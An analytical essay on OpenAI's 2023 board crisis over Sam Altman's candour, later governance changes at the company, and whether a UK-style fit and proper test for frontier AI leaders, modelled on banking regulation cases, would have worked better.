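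However, WilmerHale found that the directors "did not anticipate" that the dismissal would destabilise the company. They had not secured Mira Murati's support, prepared an explanation or held a full inquiry. On this reading, a competent board with the same powers and evidence might have made the dismissal last.

The information problem looks less severe than it first seems, because executives other than the chief executive can also inform the board. OpenAI's directors did eventually get Sutskever's memo, but they lacked evidence they could safely show to others.

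How people behaved once they knew the board's reasons helps separate the two readings. Murati is the best case for the view that any board would have lost. She knew the directors' reasons and had supplied much of their evidence, yet she still worked to bring Altman back, so more disclosure would not have changed her mind by then. Emmett Shear's behaviour supports the other reading. He owed Altman nothing, and he wanted evidence from the directors. If they had documented their case well, they might at least have kept their own appointee.

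The timing also supports the second reading. The directors had more than two days to explain themselves before the staff letter began circulating. They also chose to act a few weeks before the planned share sale. If they had waited until employees had been paid, the staff would have had less to lose, although anyone who kept shares would still have cared about the company's value.

By the summer of 2026, much of what the prior board had withheld was public, some of it under oath, and Altman was still chief executive. That suggests, if only roughly, that evidence alone would not have been enough in 2023. But Farrow spoke to investors who had supported Altman, some of whom described playing a key role in his return. They told him they had given Altman the benefit of the doubt, and one prominent investor now thought the problem was lasting. Altman told Farrow that it came from a tendency to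 please people and avoid conflict, and that he had at least partly moved past it. If those investors are describing their own thinking honestly, Altman might have lost some of the support he needed had there been better evidence in November 2023. They would have seen it while the conduct was recent and before OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

Musk's lawyer played the jury a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman said that although the board had the legal ability to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, he clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. The original remark is a striking concession from the man who benefited, but it does not show why the board's power failed. The board may never have been able to win, or it may have botched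 its chance.

Any board would have found it hard to remove Altman in November 2023, and OpenAI's board made it close to impossible. One badly prepared dismissal can't show what a well-prepared one would have achieved, so it doesn't establish that private boards cannot check their leaders. It does show that a board needs to prepare evidence it can share, a successor who will stand by the decision, and some assurance from the main investor. A board that tries to arrange all this in secret, inside the company that the chief executive runs, is quite likely to be found out before it is ready.

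### What has changed since

In March 2024 OpenAI added three directors with experience of large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. With Altman back, the board had seven members. Removing him by simple majority would still have taken four votes, but insiders now held one seat instead of three. This made removal somewhat easier on paper, and experienced directors are less likely to repeat the mistakes of 2023. But the new directors also inherited the board's public declaration that Altman was the right leader.

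OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, created new board committees and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline is the most useful of these for checking candour, because it is meant to let staff report problems anonymously. It would help less with complaints like Murati's, since an executive who describes a private conversation with Altman more or less identifies herself. It is also unclear how well the other measures work. In May 2026 the US House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts, including his own. It was concerned that he might be using OpenAI to raise the value of other companies he had a stake in. Altman responded in court that month that he had disclosed his conflicts.

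The larger change came in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake of about 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. OpenAI had at first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. The non-profit kept that oversight after more than a year of scrutiny, which ended when Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general signed a memorandum with OpenAI that also keeps the non-profit in control (California Attorney General,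 2025).

Several of the conditions affect how a future board could deal with a chief executive it didn't trust:

- The non-profit alone has authority over who sits on the for-profit's board, Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* notes. Angry shareholders therefore can't vote out directors who dismiss a popular chief executive. This makes removal easier, or at least preserves a protection that the prior board had.
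- Within a year, the non-profit's board had to include at least two members who do not also sit on the for-profit's board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). They can ask questions with some independence, which helps, but two directors can't carry a vote on a board of any size.
- OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major governance changes. That makes it harder to weaken the board's powers quietly, though it does nothing to make a board use them.
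- The for-profit's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they make decisions about safety and security. The campaign group behind Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) considers this the most important of 20 concessions, in a deal that it still regards as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

The last condition may be less useful than it looks in a case like Altman's. WilmerHale found that his 2023 dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. If directors of the new corporation dismissed a chief executive for the same reasons, shareholders could argue that this was an ordinary business decision in which their interests should have counted. The prior board did not face that argument, because its duty was always to the mission. The restructuring may therefore have slightly weakened the directors' legal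 position in dismissals over candour.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the non-profit's control "illusory" because, he says, there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The board's firing of Altman in November 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure doesn't help OpenAI's case. Farrow reports that a director apparently wanted to vote against the conversion to a for-profit but was recorded as abstaining, after a lawyer warned that a vote against could attract scrutiny. OpenAI disputes this. If it is true, outsiders can't rely on the board's records to show when a director objects.

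OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public could matter more than any of these rules. The company filed confidential paperwork for the listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September Altman said it would not rush, according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from investors in the meantime, at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had cut both figures because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

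Until OpenAI goes public, removing Altman is probably harder than it was in 2023. Employees and investors are again waiting for a large share sale that a leadership crisis could delay, and the company is worth more than ten times as much. A listing would ease some of this pressure and add some outside scrutiny, since a public company must disclose a great deal and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. Farrow points out that shareholders could also use section 220 of Delaware's corporate law to demand documents about the WilmerHale review. They may not get much, because the investigators wrote no report and legal privilege could protect the lawyers' work.

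## Would an outside fit and proper test have done better?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and took him back without needing anyone's permission. The directors of a British bank can also dismiss their chief executive, but they need a regulator's approval to appoint one. The regulator applies a fit and proper test of whether a person has the honesty, competence and financial soundness to hold a senior post. British regulators have tested bankers for long enough to have some successes and some embarrassing failures, so their record can help us judge what such a test might do at a frontier AI developer.

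### How the UK test works

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which dates from 2016, makes named senior people in financial firms subject to assessment and personally accountable. It is run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The regime covers posts including chief executive and executive director, as well as people at a parent company who have significant influence over the regulated firm. Covering people at the parent would matter at a company like OpenAI, where a non-profit controls the business.

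Nobody may take up one of these posts without the regulator's prior approval. The law allows the regulator to give it only if it is satisfied that the candidate is fit and proper, and that wording favours the regulator. In *Saranac Partners Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024), the Upper Tribunal confirmed that the FCA does not have to prove a candidate unfit, but only to show that it is not satisfied he is fit.

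*FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation*, a page in the FCA's handbook, lists what the regulator considers, including whether a candidate was "candid and truthful" in past dealings with regulators of any kind. The FCA also considers adverse findings in civil cases, justified complaints, and dismissal from a job or a position of trust. A resignation can count too, if it was requested in circumstances that cast doubt on the person's honesty. The FCA weighs each case individually, and even a criminal conviction does not automatically lead to refusal. It also expects the firm to make its own checks, including with previous employers.

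Senior managers still have a duty of candour after approval. They must act with integrity and be open and cooperative with regulators. They must also disclose anything of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice", even if it has not asked.

If the FCA thinks someone has broken these rules, it investigates and can compel people to hand over documents. It then issues a warning notice, considers the person's written and spoken responses, and issues a decision notice. The person can take that decision to the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the FCA, before any penalty or ban becomes final.

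The government now wants to relax pre-approval. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, proposes letting regulators choose some posts for which firms would assess candidates themselves and notify the regulator. This needs an act of Parliament. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) reports that the bill had its first reading in the House of Lords on 19 May. It had not become law by early November, when Salem and Borley (2026) discussed it in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*. Lawyers have warned that notification could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. Chief executives of large banks will probably still need pre-approval, since many who asked the Treasury for change wanted regulators to keep assessing the most senior posts.

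### Jes Staley's letter to the regulator

Jes Staley was chief executive of Barclays from December 2015 to October 2021. In August 2019, after press reports about his links to Jeffrey Epstein, whom US prosecutors had charged with sex trafficking, the FCA asked the bank for written assurance that its board had looked into the matter and was comfortable. Barclays' chair, Nigel Higgins, replied on 8 October that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". Staley had read and approved a draft of the letter.

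Higgins and his colleague Bob Hoyt, who drafted the letter, had relied on Staley's own account, according to the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025). Hoyt testified that only Staley knew the facts. The FCA, the outside overseer, relied on that account too, so at that point it had done no better than the board. The official who received the letter saw no need to look further because he understood that the relationship had not been close.

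That changed because JP Morgan, Staley's former employer, told the FCA in November 2019 that it had found documents about the relationship during US investigations. The FCA compelled the bank to produce the emails, more than 1,200 in total, and opened an investigation in December. In some of them Staley described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The two men had also been in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015.

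Staley denied that the letter was misleading. He argued that its only purpose was to tell the FCA that neither he nor Barclays had known of or been involved in Epstein's crimes, that others had drafted it, and that "contact" meant meeting in person. On 26 June 2025 the tribunal rejected this defence. It found that he knew both statements were inaccurate and had acted recklessly in approving them. In this area of law, recklessness about the truth of a statement that others may rely on shows a lack of integrity, even if the tribunal does not find dishonesty. The tribunal also accepted that there was no evidence that he had acted without integrity at any other time in his career.

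The FCA had decided in 2023 to fine him about £1.8 million. The tribunal upheld his ban from senior posts in financial services but reduced the fine, because Barclays had since withheld deferred shares that the FCA had counted as part of his income. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), dated 23 July, set the fine at £1,107,306.92.

Five years and nine months passed between the letter and that notice, and Staley ran Barclays for almost two of those years while the investigation was open. The FCA was also lucky that JP Morgan came forward. But once the FCA had a lead, it could obtain evidence that Barclays' chair had never seen, and the tribunal explained its conclusions in a public judgment of more than 500 numbered paragraphs. Altman's case produced a summary of a few paragraphs, written by the company he runs.

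### OpenAI under the same rules

Suppose that when Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, the United States had a regulator with the FCA's rules and powers.

Altman would very probably have passed a fit and proper test in 2019, because he was well regarded in the industry and the directors had not yet made their complaints about him. The main difference is that someone would have had to ask Y Combinator, which he had previously run, for a reference. That would have given the board a first-hand account of his departure. In 2023 the board had only Sutskever's third-hand claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, said publicly in 2024 that it had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

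The regulator could have made more difference once senior staff began to complain. Murati and Sutskever might well have held covered posts themselves, and would then have had to tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know. Murati could have reported the GPT-4 Turbo conversation to the regulator instead of passing screenshots to a colleague. The regulator could have used its own powers to question Jason Kwon and obtain any messages between him and Altman, which might have settled what Kwon told Altman. It is less certain that Murati or Sutskever would have reported anything. Sutskever had waited at least a year for a board that he thought would listen, and Murati regarded her complaints as management matters.

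The board could still have dismissed Altman that Friday and put Murati in charge. UK firms may at first fill an unforeseen vacancy without approval, and since April 2026 they have had 12 weeks to apply for it, under the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). But the directors would have had to explain the dismissal to the regulator, which would have forced them to turn "not consistently candid" into specific allegations. They could have done so without revealing Murati's involvement to the staff. Altman would also have had a chance to answer before the regulator reached any finding against him. WilmerHale faulted the directors for dismissing him without such a chance.

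None of this would have calmed the employees over the weekend, and they would probably have revolted anyway. The regulator would have worked in private, so staff would have known as little about the allegations as they did in reality, and the share sale would still have been in danger.

An outside test would have made the most difference on the Tuesday, if Altman had needed fresh approval to return. This would require a clear rule that dismissal ends a person's approval, even if the board changes its mind within days. The regulator would then have had an application from a man whose board had just removed him for a lack of candour, and it could hardly have been satisfied of his honesty by that evening. Altman would still have needed its approval even after the staff letter had made the directors give way.

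Being a founder would not have exempted him from such a test. Thomas Kalaris, a former Barclays executive, founded the wealth manager Saranac Partners in 2015, and in 2020 the firm applied for him to become its chief executive. The FCA refused because of answers he had given it in interviews in 2013 and 2014. In 2024 the tribunal upheld the refusal, finding that some of those answers lacked candour and that he had been dishonest in both interviews.

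An outside test would also have weakened Microsoft's offer. The prior board could remove Altman from OpenAI but couldn't stop him from working elsewhere in the industry, so his staff could threaten to follow him to a new employer. If Microsoft's new research subsidiary had counted as a frontier AI developer, he would have needed approval to lead it too. Employees could still have moved there, but perhaps without Altman.

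OpenAI might have looked for a way round the rules. The 12-week allowance covers temporary or unforeseen vacancies, and a desperate board might have tried to use it to bring Altman back as his own interim replacement. He could also have returned as an "adviser" whose instructions everyone still followed. A regulator would need the power to stop both.

A regulator might not have wanted to use that power. Officials would have seen the same staff letter as the directors, and few would want to be responsible for the collapse of the country's best-known AI company. The UK regime lets regulators compromise by attaching conditions or a time limit to an approval. The Treasury says they rarely do so, partly because the formal notices carry a stigma. A six-month approval during an investigation would have resembled what OpenAI did, except that people outside the company's board would have made the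 final decision.

On the public evidence, a reasonable regulator could have either approved or rejected Altman. It would have asked whether it was satisfied of his honesty, which is a harder standard for him to meet than WilmerHale's conclusion that his conduct "did not mandate removal". If the regulator had approved him, outsiders might have learned little more than they did from OpenAI's summary, because an ordinary approval does not come with a published judgment.

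### Can regulators judge character?

Regulators sometimes approve people they should have rejected. Paul Flowers became chair of the Co-operative Bank in April 2010 with the approval of the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor. *Co-op Bank boss Paul Flowers was right choice at the time* (Moore, 2014) reports that a three-man panel had interviewed him for 90 minutes. *Co-op regulator leaves MPs incredulous* (The Irish Times) reports that the regulator had not asked for references. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013, the year he left. Parliament's Treasury Committee (2014) found that he lacked the minimum skills for the job and that "the regulator should not have permitted his appointment". Clive Adamson, who had led the panel, told the committee that he stood by his decision.

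The FCA eventually banned Flowers from the industry in March 2018, as Thomas (2018) reported in *FCA bans former Co-op Bank chairman Paul Flowers from financial services*. He had left the bank almost five years earlier, and the FCA based the ban on his misuse of his work phone and email and his disregard for rules, not on his ignorance of banking.

An entry test for AI leaders would probably catch few people who lack candour. Ignorance of banking ought to be easier to detect in an interview than a tendency to mislead colleagues, and the panel missed Flowers's ignorance. Defenders of the test can fairly point out that the system he passed no longer applies to banks. The committee called it "a narrow box-ticking exercise" that checked people on entry and then provided very little oversight, and the 2016 regime was meant to correct this. Even so, most of the benefit for AI companies would have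 to come after appointment, when there is conduct to investigate and someone with the power to demand documents.

Later investigations are difficult too, because even judges can disagree about integrity. In January 2021 the FCA withdrew its approval of Mr Markou, the chief executive and sole director of a small financial firm. The Upper Tribunal held that the FCA had not shown he lacked integrity, but the Court of Appeal largely overturned that ruling, according to A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal overturns Upper Tribunal decision* (2025).

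Markou's case took about four years, and so did Kalaris's, counting from the application to the tribunal's judgment. A frontier AI developer can release several generations of models in that time. Routine decisions are much quicker. The PRA's median time for senior manager cases fell from 62 days to 28 in the year to February 2026. But disputed cases matter here, and the effect of delay depends on whether the person can work in the meantime. Staley kept his job while the FCA investigated him, but Kalaris needed pre-approval and could not start his. If Altman had needed fresh approval, a two-year dispute would have kept him out whether or not he deserved it. Any version of the test for AI would need a short deadline for reinstatements and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it.

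### Candour to a board and candour to a regulator

OpenAI's previous board accused Altman of not being candid with its members. The FCA's cases against Staley and Kalaris concerned what each man told the regulator or let others tell it. Staley had also given his chair a misleading impression, but the FCA punished him for the letter to the regulator. An executive could be scrupulously honest with officials, who can end his career, and still withhold information from his directors.

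The UK's integrity rule partly meets this objection, because it covers reckless statements to anyone who may rely on them. If an investigation established that Altman had told Murati something about the safety review without caring whether it was true, that could count. Silence is harder to fit under the rule. The complaint with the best evidence, that nobody told the board about the launch of ChatGPT, involves no false statement. The regulator might call that a failure of care, but calling it a lack of integrity would be a stretch. If the aim is to make boards better informed, the rules for AI companies should require chief executives to be candid with their directors as well as with the regulator.

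### The risk of political use

A government could use the test against companies it dislikes. A regulator has a lot of room to refuse when it must be satisfied that someone is honest and need not prove that they are dishonest. Courts can correct only some misuse of that power. When the Upper Tribunal reviews a refused application, it must dismiss the challenge if the decision was one a reasonable regulator could have made, even if the judges would have decided differently. A hostile official might not need to refuse, since leaving an application undecided would do much the same damage.

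The usual safeguards are published criteria, written reasons and an independent tribunal, and they help. In Kalaris's case the judges heard his evidence and made their own findings of fact, some of them in his favour. But the safeguards work less well if the head of the regulator can lose the job for displeasing a president or minister. Employees and investors can't overturn a regulator's refusal, which makes the test effective in Altman's case but also makes it dangerous. One way to limit the danger would be to reverse the burden of proof for people already in post, so that the regulator had to establish specific misconduct before removing them. That would make it harder to drive out a critic of the government, but also harder to remove a chief executive whose directors had merely stopped trusting him.

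### Profit pressure would remain

Vetting Altman would have done nothing about the planned share sale, Microsoft's investment or the race with other developers, so an honest successor would have faced the same pressure to release products quickly. This is a good argument against relying on a fitness test alone, which banking regulators don't do either. They also set rules for banks themselves, such as how much capital they must hold. The Co-operative Bank, its regulator and its auditor all failed to spot a capital shortfall until it was too late, and a better chair might not have found it sooner. But rules about companies often rely on what executives report, so they work less well if the executives are not candid.

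A test could also make recruitment harder. Several firms told the Treasury that the prospect of personal accountability puts off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. Paperwork would be less of a problem, since the strongest complaints about it came from firms that must certify thousands of staff every year, while a test for the leaders of frontier AI developers might cover a few dozen people.

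### What anyone has actually proposed

As of early December 2026, no bill or published paper appears to propose a fit and proper test for the people who run frontier AI developers. *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents and criticism that two watchdog groups published in June 2025, comes closest. It calls for exceptionally high standards for those leading the development of AGI, but does not propose giving a regulator the power to approve or refuse them.

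Recent laws deal with companies and their models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would also address companies and models, not the fitness of the people in charge.

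SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and it protects some employees who report such dangers. But the duty to be truthful falls on the company, and it would not have covered most of the prior board's complaints, such as those about the ownership of the Startup Fund or what Altman allegedly told one director about another.
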